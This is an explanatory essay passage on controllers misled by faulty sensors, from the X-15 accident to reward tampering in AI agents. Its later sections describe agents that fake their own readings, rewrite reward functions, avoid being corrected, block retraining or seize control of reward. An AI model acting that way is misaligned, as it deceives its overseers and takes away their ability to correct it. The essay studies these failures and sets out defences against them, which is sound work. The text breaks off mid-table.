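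The estimator in the fourth case avoids this difficulty because it doesn't use a model of the aircraft. It finds the bias in the pitch-rate readings the way Hitomi's software was meant to, by adding up the readings and comparing the sum with an independent measurement of the pitch angle, for instance from satellite navigation. For airspeed, it combines the aircraft's position over the ground with a measurement of the wind. Both estimates settled within a second. Without them, the standard controller put the aircraft into a descent of about 9 degrees.

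The independent measurements must be accurate because the method cannot correct for errors in them. A wind measurement that is wrong by 3 m/s adds a 3 m/s error to the estimated airspeed bias, and the aircraft flies at the wrong speed. The simulations also cover only constant biases and a linear model of one flight condition, and Patre and Joshi chose the adaptation speeds by trial and error.

### The X-15 and a stand-in for stability

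On 15 November 1967 an X-15, an American rocket-powered research aircraft, broke up while descending from the edge of space, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. The aircraft was the only one of the three X-15s with an adaptive flight control system, the Honeywell MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the first and only fatal aerospace accident in a crewed vehicle with such a system.

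The MH-96 was meant to use the highest gain that the aircraft could tolerate at each moment. That value changed enormously during a flight because the control surfaces had almost no effect at the top of the trajectory and a large effect near the ground. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes the method. The system raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate, a point called the critical gain. An electronic filter picked out movements near the frequency of that oscillation. The system lowered the gain when these movements exceeded a preset level and raised it when they stayed below that level.

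The system here was meant to control the stability margin, which is how much further the gain could rise before the loop became unstable. It could not measure this margin directly, so it used the filtered oscillation as its reading. That reading could be wrong in either direction. In *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, Thompson and Welsh list turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements among the signals that could pass through the filter. These signals looked like the start of an oscillation, so the system lowered the gain below the critical value. Large, slow commands drove the electronics to their limits, which hid the real oscillation, and the system then raised the gain past the critical value.

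Mechanical play in the controls caused a similar error. While nothing moved, there was no oscillation to detect, so the gain rose slowly. The next disturbance large enough to take up the play produced a brief burst of shaking. Engineers found this on a ground simulator and reduced the shaking by limiting servo speed and making the gain drop faster.

The system worked for most purposes. It flew 65 times with only two lasting failures. Pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain system on other X-15s during re-entry, when it damped out swings earlier, but rated the two about equally in the thicker air where the aircraft spent much of each flight. Thompson and Welsh found that the gain was away from its critical value more often than not, usually without the pilot noticing. On two flights, however, saturation briefly left the pilot without roll control.

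Adams's flight produced errors in both directions. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reports that an electric motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc one minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. The noise repeatedly pushed the gain down. This would have mattered little in the lower atmosphere, but the MH-96 also used the gain to control the small rockets that steered the aircraft in thin air, arming them when the gain rose above 90% of its maximum and disarming them when it fell below 60%. The rockets were therefore off for most of the time above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this.

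Adams switched to a separate hand control for the rockets. He apparently misread his attitude display, which he had set to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, and turned the aircraft the wrong way. It was sideways to its flight path at about 73 km when it entered a spin. A circuit designed to detect a failed gyroscope then cut off the yaw gyroscope, because the aircraft was turning faster than 20 degrees per second. The gyroscope was measuring the turn correctly, so the circuit removed good data, as happened with Hitomi's star tracker.

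During the spin, the large commands and rotations hid the oscillation, and the gains climbed to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 km, but the pitch loop became unstable. The tail surfaces swung back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Since the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams had no effective control of either. The air grew denser as the aircraft fell, and at about 18 km the forces tore it apart.

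Barshi and colleagues blame the accident on failures in the aircraft's design and in ground control, neither of which alerted Adams to his control problems and unreliable data. They cite management's failure to require environmental testing of the experiment that arced as an underlying cause. They also think the flight could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. Adaptive control explains a narrower part of the accident. Electrical noise and saturation corrupted the signal that set the gain, and a wrong gain first left Adams without the rockets and later shook the aircraft until it broke up.

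Dydek and colleagues had offered a different account in 2008. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the control surface on one side. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb, went into a spin and developed the sustained oscillation. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings early in the real flight, and the simulated aircraft, unlike Adams's, never came out of its spin.

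Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a controller whose stability they could prove, and it completed the simulated flight despite the same damage. They conclude that such a controller would have brought all 200 or so X-15 flights home safely, but this claims too much. The simulation shows that the new controller can cope with a weakened control surface, whereas the surviving evidence points to electrical noise, disarmed rockets and a misread display. They worked largely from the radio transcript because they believed that no recorded flight data was available, although Thompson and Welsh had published a time history of the gain and control movements decades before. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more guarded and discusses how the controller "might have led" to the crash.

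The NASA analysis, *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), is the better guide to the cause of the accident because it draws on reconstructed flight data and treats the electrical, control and instrument failures together. The 2008 work remains useful for its design of a replacement controller, which, unlike the MH-96, takes account of the actuators' limits. The replacement calculates how much of the tracking error comes from saturation and adapts only to the rest.

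### Learning controllers in buildings

Some newer controllers use machine learning to adjust thousands of parameters at once. Buildings are a natural place to try them but contain many neglected sensors.

A fixed controller can be quite tolerant of some sensor errors. In *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing*, Saad Saoud (2026) simulated 30 days of ventilation in 20 zones and compared the controller's decisions with those of an identical controller that received the true carbon dioxide concentration. The controllers increased the airflow when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. Their decisions differed 2.6% of the time with normal sensor drift and 7.0% of the time with eight times as much. Even with the larger drift, the share of time that carbon dioxide was above the threshold changed by only about 0.2 percentage points.

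Smoothing the readings by taking the median of the last three made the decisions worse. Disagreement under normal drift rose from 2.6% to 6.3% because the smoothing delayed the controller's response to each threshold crossing.

The simulated drift had little effect on air quality, largely because it wandered up and down with an average of zero, so needless ventilation and missed ventilation roughly balanced. Saad Saoud points out that a constant bias could do more damage and names it as the next thing to test. The controller also did not learn, so a bad reading could cause one bad decision but could not change how the controller responded to the next reading.

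*Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a house trial of reinforcement learning, in which a program learned to run the heating and cooling from the results of its own actions. The program received the temperature of the air returning to the equipment but could act only by changing the thermostat's setpoint. The thermostat relied on its own, coarser sensor and often stopped the equipment early. The house used less energy than the program had predicted, and the program learned from biased records of its actions' effects. The researchers accepted this because the return-air sensor was more precise and better reflected the whole house.

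This could have happened with both sensors working. Suppose the program asks for an hour of heating and the thermostat allows only half an hour. The records then show an hour of heating but half the expected warming. A program that relied on these records would wrongly learn that the heater is weak, and that error would affect every later decision.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system for cooling hotels. One part forecasts the next temperature reading from each cooling unit, compares the forecast with the actual reading five minutes later, and adjusts itself at once. Because every reading is also a training example, the designers put five safeguards between the sensors and the model. These handle missing and impossible values, limit temperatures to a physical range, and cap how far any one update can move the model's parameters. However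 wrong a single reading is, its direct effect on each parameter is no larger than one ordinary step, and the next good reading pushes the parameter back.

The safeguards worked against brief faults. When the team replayed data from one hotel, three sudden errors of 3 to 5 °C faded within nine five-minute cycles. But this protection depends on the next reading being good. A sensor with a lamp beside it reports a plausible but biased value every five minutes, 288 times a day, and each value moves the model a small permitted step in the same direction. After enough steps, the model accurately forecasts the biased reading.

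The published accuracy cannot reveal such an error, because the forecasts were compared with later readings from the same sensors. The forecasts for the hotel's air-handling units were off by 0.37 °C on average over three months, which is a good result. But if one of those sensors had read 3 °C high throughout, the model would have learned to forecast 3 °C high, and its score would hardly have changed.

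A second part of the system learns how far to open each chilled-water valve. It trains every night on records of past operation, and its reward depends on comfort and energy use. Ali and colleagues give no comfort penalty while the temperature is within 0.5 °C of the setpoint and the full penalty from 2 °C. If a sensor reads 3 °C high, a room that is actually 3 °C too cold would therefore get a perfect comfort score. Fixed rules outside the learned part limit each valve to a movement of 10 percentage points per cycle. This prevents sudden large errors, but not persistent ones, because a valve can still go from closed to fully open in 50 minutes.

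Nobody yet knows how the valve controller would perform in practice. Since September 2026 it has run on 104 units in one hotel in "shadow" mode, recording its recommendations without carrying them out. Ali and colleagues plan to judge any savings by comparing the building's energy meter with a forecast of what the old controls would have used in the same weather, and they keep this calculation inaccessible to the learning system. The independent meter is a sound check on energy use, but it does not measure comfort. If a sensor read low and left guests too warm, the reduced cooling would count as a saving.

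## When the controller can change its own reading

In the cases so far, faults, poor placement or saturation made the readings wrong, and the controllers acted on them. The problem changes when a controller can alter the reading directly and some process selects its actions by their score. Producing a false reading may then be the easiest way to score well, so a more capable controller can leave the room colder than a less capable one would.

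### A lamp that costs less than heat

Give the heated room a second actuator, a lamp beside the sensor that a program can dim. Each kilowatt of lamp power warms the room by 10 °C, as any heater would, and raises the reading by a further 100 °C. With d for the outdoor temperature, P for the heater's power and q for the lamp's:

room = d + 10P + 10q

reading = d + 10P + 110q

The program has to hold the reading at 20 °C with as little electricity as possible. Raising the reading by one degree takes 100 watts of heating or about 9 watts of lamp power, so the program uses only the lamp.

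| Outdoors (°C) | Method | Power (kW) | Reading (°C) | Room (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Heater | 2.00 | 20 | 20 |
| 0 | Lamp | 0.18 | 20 | 1.8 |
| −10 | Heater | 3.00 | 20 | 20 |
| −10 | Lamp | 0.27 | 20 | −7.3 |

An ordinary thermostat can't change how much of its output goes to the lamp. If an electrician mistakenly wired a twentieth of the output to the lamp, the reading would rise by 15 °C per kilowatt and the room would settle at 13.3 °C. That is a large error, but the lamp's share would stay at a twentieth. A program that can choose the share raises it until the heater is off.

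It can do this without planning or any understanding of lamps. Suppose the heater starts at 2 kW. Each day the program adds 10 watts to the lamp's power, lets the heater bring the reading back to 20 °C, and keeps the change if total power has fallen. Each addition cuts the heater's power by 110 watts, so it saves 100 watts overall and cools the room by 1 °C. After 18 days the program has cut electricity use by nine-tenths, and the room is at 2 °C.

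The program has enough information to avoid this, but its objective doesn't reward doing so. It has access to the lamp's power, so it could subtract 100 °C per kilowatt from the reading to get the true temperature, just as a thermostat beside a heater can subtract the plume's effect.

A more flexible objective fails in the same way. The earlier comfort cost was J = (T − 21)² + 20P, where T is the room's temperature. If the program calculates J from the reading and the total power, the lowest cost it can reach with the heater alone is 41. With the lamp, the calculated cost falls to 3.8 while the true cost rises to 369.

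The program will use the lamp even if the lamp's direct effect on the reading is weak. If the lamp added only 1 °C per kilowatt beyond its ordinary heating, it would still need slightly less power than the heater to produce the same reading. The program would switch to it completely if it were powerful enough, leaving the room at 18.2 °C. Limiting the lamp's power limits the harm. A 60-watt lamp adds at most 6 °C to the reading, so the room stays at 14 °C or above as long as the heater can supply the rest.

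### Five conditions

This kind of failure needs all of the following:

1. There is a direct path to the reading.
2. The controller has an action that uses it.
3. Search or learning can find that action.
4. The action costs less than the intended way of getting the same reading.
5. The objective depends on the reading, not on the target quantity itself.

The thermostat beside its heater met the first two conditions but not the third, because it follows a fixed rule and does not search. In the room with the lamp, a change in prices could make the fourth condition fail only if electricity for the lamp cost more than 11 times as much as electricity for the heater.

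An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can behave normally until a way to change its own reading comes within range, so a test that ends before then will miss the problem. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, simulated an agent looking for a reward dispenser in a maze. One tile let the agent modify itself so that everything it perceived carried the maximum reward. The agent planned six steps ahead and explored normally until that tile came within range. It then abandoned the dispenser, went straight to the tile, and did nothing useful afterward.

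### Tracing every path from action to score

A designer can check for the first two conditions before running anything:

1. List everything the controller can do, including changing setpoints, writing to files and sending messages to people.
2. Work backwards from the score to everything that affects it, such as the program that calculates it, the stored data, the wiring, the sensors and the air around them.
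3. Draw an arrow wherever one item can affect another.
4. Follow every route from an action to the score, and mark the routes that bypass the target quantity.
5. For each marked route, find out how far it can move the reading and what each degree costs, and compare this with the intended route.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) provides a formal basis for this kind of audit. It represents an agent's decisions, its reward and everything in between as a causal diagram. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to its reward. Even then, the agent may have no incentive to influence it, because the diagram does not show how strong the effect is or whether it raises or lowers the reward, so the audit needs the fifth step. An arrow may also be missing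 because the person who drew the diagram did not know about that causal link.

The learned valve controller in Ali and colleagues' hotel cooling system is a good candidate for an audit.

| Route to the score | Passes through the guests' air? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Valve, room air, temperature reading | Yes | Intended route |
| Valve, cold air leaving the unit, temperature reading | No | Whether cold air reaches the sensor before it mixes with the room's air |
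| Valve, energy use | No | Intended route, but check that the energy figure covers everything the valve affects |
| Learning program, stored records | No | Whether the program can alter the records it trains on |

The second route matters most. If cold air from the unit blows on a sensor, opening the valve lowers the reading more than it cools the room, so guests can be too warm while the comfort score is perfect. The program could learn this without experimenting, because it trains on records of past operation, when the old controls opened and closed the valves every day. The limit of 10 percentage points per movement would slow the program down but would not prevent it from using this effect.

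The planned check of savings against the building's energy meter is more reliable. Unless the diagram is missing an arrow, the program can change the result only by changing how much energy the building uses, because it has no access to the calculation.

### Cotton in the air monitors

People can also meet all five conditions, as officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an did in 2016. Jane Li reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the central government had declared "war on pollution" two years earlier and that environmental officials were under pressure to improve air quality.

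According to an English account of the court case on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, a monitoring station moved to the roof of a university building in Xi'an's Chang'an district in February 2016. One defendant used the move to get the station's key and memorize the password to its monitors. From March to June, he and a colleague repeatedly entered the station and stuffed cotton yarn into the air samplers. A third defendant knew what they were doing but did not stop it, and asked only that the pollution index come down.

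The cotton was the direct path to a lower reading, and the key let the officials use it. People can think of such an action without trial and error, and blocking a sampler costs far less than cleaning a city's air. The officials had been asked for a lower index, which met the last condition because cotton could lower the index as well as cleaner air could.

NDTV, citing a local newspaper, reported that abnormal readings alerted the national environmental authority, which led to a police investigation. The residual that exposed the tampering was therefore available only because someone outside the district was looking at the data. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi'an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that seven people received prison sentences of 15 to 22 months in June 2017. It also describes a case in Yanliang, another Xi'an district, where the head of the environmental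 bureau had used cotton balls.

Better locks would have stopped this method, but not all others. *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li, 2018) reports a later case elsewhere in China that involved a water truck and required no key. The environment ministry, which runs more than 1,300 stations, admitted that repeated attempts of this kind showed a lack of effective punishment. Punishment affects the fourth condition by raising the expected penalty for tampering, but only if tampering is likely to be detected.

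### The delusion box

Computer scientists have studied the most extreme form of this problem, where the agent completely controls its inputs. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagine a "delusion box" that everything the agent observes must pass through first. The box initially changes nothing, but the agent can program it to alter the observations in any way.

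Their agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations. Ring and Orseau compare four, which differ in what they maximize:

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward, which is part of its observations | Yes, to show the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal defined by observations, the sooner the better | Yes, to show the goal as reached |
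| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to show something predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | No |

They also work out when the reinforcement-learning agent must start using the box. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and let r be the average reward it expects without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box brings an expected reward of at least p, because if the box exists it can supply a reward of 1. Leaving the box alone brings at most pr + (1 − p), even if the agent would earn a perfect reward in every world without a box. The first is larger when

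p > 1/(2 − r)

An agent that expects to earn 0.5 by ordinary means therefore uses the box by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. An agent that expects to earn 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure. An agent needs less evidence for the box when it expects to earn less from its intended task.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids using the box constantly because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. In the heated room, such an agent would learn what the lamp does and then move on. But it would also have no reason to keep the room warm, so its immunity would be of little use in a thermostat.

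Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. An agent that already receives the maximum reward can lose it only if something changes the agent, so in a simplified case the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to survive. This agent can replace the reward and leave its other observations intact, so it can still watch for threats.

These results concern ideal agents that no computer could run, and Ring and Orseau present them as arguments, not rigorous proofs. They also assume that the agent has already explored enough to suspect that the box exists, which amounts to assuming that the third of the five conditions holds.

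### When the score is the only evidence

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that designing an agent to maximize the true reward, and to treat the observed reward only as evidence of it, does not solve the problem in general. In the paper's model, each situation, or state, has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward.

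Their first theorem covers the case where any pattern of true rewards and any corruption is possible. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it earns than the best possible agent would. The theorem states that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Wherever the true reward is x in the first, it is 1 − x in the second, and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are identical. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 100.

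Suppose that the best agent in the first world earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror world, each agent earns 100 minus what it earns in the first, so the best and worst earnings are again 90 and 10. An agent that earns 80 in the first world has a regret of 10 there, but it earns only 20 in the mirror world, for a regret of 70. Any agent's two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more. The worst agent in either world has a regret of 80 there.

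Avoiding the shower is therefore no safer for the robot than standing in it, because if it bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one. The two heated rooms that give identical readings at different temperatures pose the same problem.

The theorem assumes very little, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since under unlimited corruption the observed reward need not bear any relation to the true reward. Their second theorem is more troubling because it holds even when the agent knows that some states are safe and that only a few of the others are corrupt, when it can move about freely, and when high rewards are common. For some sets of possible worlds with 100 risky states, two corrupt states are enough that the agent's average regret can approach 0.99 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

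This happens because the agent eventually settles on the state that looks best given its assumptions. In some world consistent with all its observations, that state is the worst and one it neglects is the best. An agent that tries to maximize only the true reward can fail as badly here as one that maximizes the observed reward.

Both theorems describe worst cases, so they do not predict that a typical agent will fail. They do show that the agent lacks a way to check the rewards it observes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so when a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent gets no evidence that the reward is wrong. Some remedies let the agent learn about a state from outside that state.

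### Tampering with the input or with the calculation

An agent's reward function is the program that calculates its reward. Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish between an agent tampering with the function's input (measurement tampering) and tampering with the function itself, including its output and any human feedback that trains it.

They illustrate both with a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the reward function starts out wrong and favours rocks. Visiting a human user would correct it, but the grid also has tiles that let the agent change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. The agent earns the most by setting both rewards to +1 and pushing all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

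In the other version, the function counts the diamonds that the agent's camera shows in the goal area, and the agent can add fake diamonds to the image, like small pictures taped to the lens. The agent scores highest by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal.

The difference affects how a designer can defend the system. Freezing the reward program protects the calculation, but the program will still compute full reward from a false reading. Protecting the sensor doesn't stop an agent from editing the program.

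Tampering with an input can also deprive the agent of information. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, an agent that covers the lens with pictures can no longer see where it is going. Everitt and colleagues point out that giving the reward function its own sensor removes this deterrent. The usual advice to check a system with an independent instrument still holds, but the instrument must also be out of reach of any controller that searches.

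An agent can also earn an undeserved reward without tampering. Everitt and colleagues (2017) describe an agent trained on a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points and losing every race. It did not alter the score counter or its inputs. The game's designers had given points for something other than winning. A path audit would miss this fault because every point came through the intended route.

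"Wireheading" usually means tampering with the reward function itself, though some writers use the word for both kinds of tampering. The name refers to a wire in the head, as in experiments that Olds and Milner published in 1954, where rats could press a button to send current through an electrode in the brain. According to Everitt and colleagues (2021), the rats quickly became addicted and even neglected to eat and sleep.

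### Do trained agents seek reward?

The theory above mostly assumes an agent that maximizes its reward. Researchers disagree about whether training with rewards produces such agents.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that sufficiently advanced artificial agents would probably take control of their reward, with catastrophic consequences. We can apply their argument to the heated room. While the lamp is off, the program can't tell from experience whether its score depends on the temperature of the room's air or the temperature of the sensor. A program that plans far ahead benefits from knowing which it is, and it can find out by running the lamp for ten minutes. If the score depends on the sensor, the program does better by using the lamp from then on, and it also has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging the lamp.

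The argument concerns agents that plan over a long period in an environment they have to learn about. It rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts accordingly.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. It can test the two explanations cheaply.
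5. If no theoretical argument rules out taking over the reward, an agent with enough possible actions can probably find a way.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

Whether the third and fourth assumptions hold depends heavily on the setting. A program trained only on chess positions may never form the hypothesis that its reward is a number in a computer, because "winning gives reward" is a much simpler explanation. A program that maximizes reward over only the next five minutes has no reason to run a ten-minute experiment. The argument is strongest for agents that act in the physical world over months or years.

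In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about misspecified objectives in general. They acknowledge that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system scores well in undesirable ways, have been benign, and that designers can usually correct the objective. But they argue that a fixed objective about outcomes tends to lead to catastrophe once a system is capable enough.

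In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects the premise that training produces agents that pursue reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens the computations active at those times, which are about trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it will have no history of acting to get the button pressed. It may even avoid pressing the button itself, because the reward would train it to press the button instead of putting trash in the can.

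Turner's argument also assumes model-free policy-gradient training, which makes actions more or less likely according to the rewards that followed and does not plan with a model of the world. It further assumes that the robot does not press the button by chance early on. Turner accepts that an early press would make further presses more likely, so he proposes keeping the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. He concedes that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that any real training process leads to something like AIXI.

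He adds that selecting for something does not guarantee agents that pursue it, since evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that aim at it. This refutes the claim that training must produce reward optimizers, but training might still produce them.

Critics have disputed the argument's scope. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, reports that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The clearest examples are algorithms that search ahead for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

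Cohen replies that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. An agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to work out what raises the score and then do it. Its behaviour would be the same even if it did this only because it liked winning, as a person might. Cohen also objects to Turner's use of people as evidence. Turner suggests that people rarely wirehead because they learn other values through reinforcement, whereas Cohen points to inborn drives that are not learned this way.

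Part of the disagreement is about what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal*, another forum post, separates the states an agent steers towards from the measure of success that training uses to adjust the agent. Once training stops, only the first still shapes behaviour. In an agent that keeps learning, both do. Applied to the heated room, this gives different answers for different controllers:

| Controller | Lamp present during training | Lamp added later |
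|---|---|---|
| Fixed thermostat | No training, so it never uses the lamp | Never uses it |
| Trial-and-error learner, training finished | Uses it if a trial included it | Keeps using the heater |
| Trial-and-error learner, still training | Uses it if a trial included it | Uses it after a successful trial |
| Planner that maximizes its predicted score | Uses it once its model includes the lamp's effect | Uses it once its model includes the lamp's effect |

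Turner's argument is strongest for a learner that finished training before the lamp arrived, while Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument is strongest for the planner. A learner that is still training can leave the room cold without pursuing reward in Turner's sense. For example, the program that added 10 watts a day had no concept of reward, but its trials included the lamp and its rule kept whatever worked.

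Language models do not fit neatly into the table because they learn about reward from text before anyone trains them with it. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not analysed this case. He now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, partly because a model that already has the concept of reward can have thoughts about it, which training can strengthen. Experiments on language models can test for reward-seeking more directly.

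An agent that does not value reward could still have a reason to interfere with it. Turner quotes Quintin Pope, who expects that an AI would probably want to control the button, if only to stop training from changing its values. The trash-collecting robot might therefore disable the button so that it can keep collecting trash, and its designers would lose their means of correcting it.

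## Setting an AI agent's objective so that a false reading gains nothing

Researchers disagree about whether training produces agents that pursue reward, but a designer can guard against tampering with the sensor without settling that question. One method keeps the agent from reaching the sensor. Four others leave the sensor within reach but change how the agent scores its plans or learns from its actions.

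Suppose a program that controls a room's heating has only two actions, scored in points. Heating the room, the honest action, has a true value of 1 and a reading of 1. Lighting a lamp beside the sensor, the tampering action, has a true value of 0 and a reading of 10. A program that maximizes the reading lights the lamp.

### Keeping the agent away from the sensor

An engineer would first stop the program from using the lamp to change the reading. Moving the sensor away from the lamp reduces the reading from tampering to 0. Removing the program's control of the lamp makes tampering with it impossible. Either way, heating becomes the best action.

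A barrier against tampering that sometimes fails has to fail rarely, or the program will still gain by trying. Suppose the program scores 1 for doing the task as intended, 0 for a failed attempt at tampering and 10 for a successful one. It then gains on average by trying whenever its chance of success is above 10%. If success scored 1,000, a chance above 0.1% would be enough.

The designer also has to find every direct path, which gets harder as the agent's range of action grows. Suppose each action independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of offering a path the designer overlooks. A program with 20 actions then has a 2% chance of at least one such path, and an agent with 5,000 actions has a 99% chance. An agent that can write software or send messages has far more actions than that, and it can combine them. Everitt and colleagues (2021) do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process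 to keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Suppose the program can also rewrite its reward function. The function normally returns the reading unchanged, but the program could make it always return 10. An ordinary planning agent would make this change, because it predicts a reward of 10 after the rewrite and only 1 for heating. Everitt and colleagues trace a solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing agents that could change any part of their own code. His agents judge every predicted future by their current reward function.

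The readings the agent predicts at each future step are x₁, x₂ and so on. The versions of the reward function that will be in memory at those steps are R₁, R₂ and so on, and the present version is R_now.

ordinary score = R₁(x₁) + R₂(x₂) + …

present-function score = R_now(x₁) + R_now(x₂) + …

Rewriting the function changes R₁ and R₂, which do not appear in the second sum. The room stays cold and the sensor still reads 0, so rewriting scores 0, less than heating does. Lighting the lamp changes the readings, and the present function returns 10 for a reading of 10. Present-function planning therefore removes the gain from rewriting the function but not from feeding it false inputs.

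It also works only for agents that plan by predicting outcomes. A trial-and-error learner that trains on the rewards it receives would still collect the 10 points after a rewrite.

An agent that judges outcomes by its current function may resist correction. In the grid of rocks and diamonds, the function wrongly favours rocks, and visiting the user would correct it. If the agent takes into account that it would stop gathering rocks after the visit, the visit counts as a loss under its current function, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

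Everitt and colleagues compare this agent with one that plans as if its present function will govern all its later actions, even though the function may change. This second agent gains nothing by avoiding the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. However, it does nothing to protect its function from accidental changes.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other programs can inspect the function, the agent may gain by changing it, for instance to convince them that it will cooperate.

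### Scoring the agent's estimate of the world

An agent that has learned what the lamp does can predict that lighting it will produce a reading of 10 while the room stays cold. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent calculate its score from its model of the world instead of from its observations. Lighting the lamp then scores 0 and heating the room scores 1. The agent still needs the sensor, but only to keep its model accurate.

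Hibbard wanted a remedy that, unlike knowledge-seeking, would work for many tasks. His later *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) draws on how people watch films. Events on screen change a viewer's beliefs about the story, not about the real world. An agent that made the same distinction might try the lamp to learn how it works, but would have no reason to leave it on.

The difficulty is specifying which part of the model the score should use. In a hand-written model of the room, the designer can label one variable "air temperature". A neural network has thousands of unlabelled numbers, and the designer has to work out which of them represent the air. Suppose one number follows the air and another follows the sensor. In every record of the room being heated normally, both equal 1, so the designer cannot use those records to tell which is which. They differ only when the lamp is on, with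 the first at 0 and the second at 10. If the designer bases the score on the second number, the agent will still maximize the sensor reading.

To tell the two apart, the designer needs records in which someone lit the lamp and also measured the air temperature with a separate thermometer. Even then, the network may represent other kinds of tampering differently, and the designer can't collect records of kinds that nobody has thought of.

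A correctly chosen objective can also become wrong when the agent's model is retrained. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the score rewards a high first number because it stands for a warm room, and retraining swaps the order, the score will start to favour a cold room. An agent that anticipates this may have a reason to prevent its own retraining.

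Everitt and colleagues conclude that scoring an agent's beliefs can remove the gain from false inputs, but only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's past observations contain enough information about the task. The second condition can fail when the agent relies on a single sensor, because that sensor's readings alone cannot reveal its bias.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid having to pick out the right variable. Their agent learns from its rewards what each state of the world is worth. Before acting, it predicts both the reward its sensor will show in each state the action might lead to and the reward that state should give, according to what it has learned so far. It may take the action only if the two predictions assign the same probability to every possible reward.

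Suppose the program assigns a 1% chance that a cold room with the lamp on is really worth 10 points, but is almost certain that the sensor will show 10. These predictions disagree, so the rule forbids lighting the lamp without anyone having to list it as a form of tampering. Everitt and Hutter prove that, among the actions the rule allows, the agent maximizes the expected true value of the state rather than the reading.

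The proof holds only if the two predictions agree in every situation where no tampering occurs, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build an agent that reliably meets this condition. Their analysis also focuses on a single action followed by a single reward.

### Asking about a different action

In approval-based training, a supervisor directly scores how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, so no one has to specify a reward function or interpret a model. But the agent may be able to corrupt these scores too. If lighting the lamp adds 10 points to any score the supervisor sends, a score of 0 for lighting it arrives as 10.

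Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break the link between the tampering and the score it corrupts. At each step the agent draws two actions independently, using the same probabilities for both. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and it learns only about the action it asked about. If the program currently heats half the time and lights the lamp half the time, the four combinations are equally likely:

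| Action carried out | Action asked about | Supervisor's score | Score received |
|---|---|---|---|
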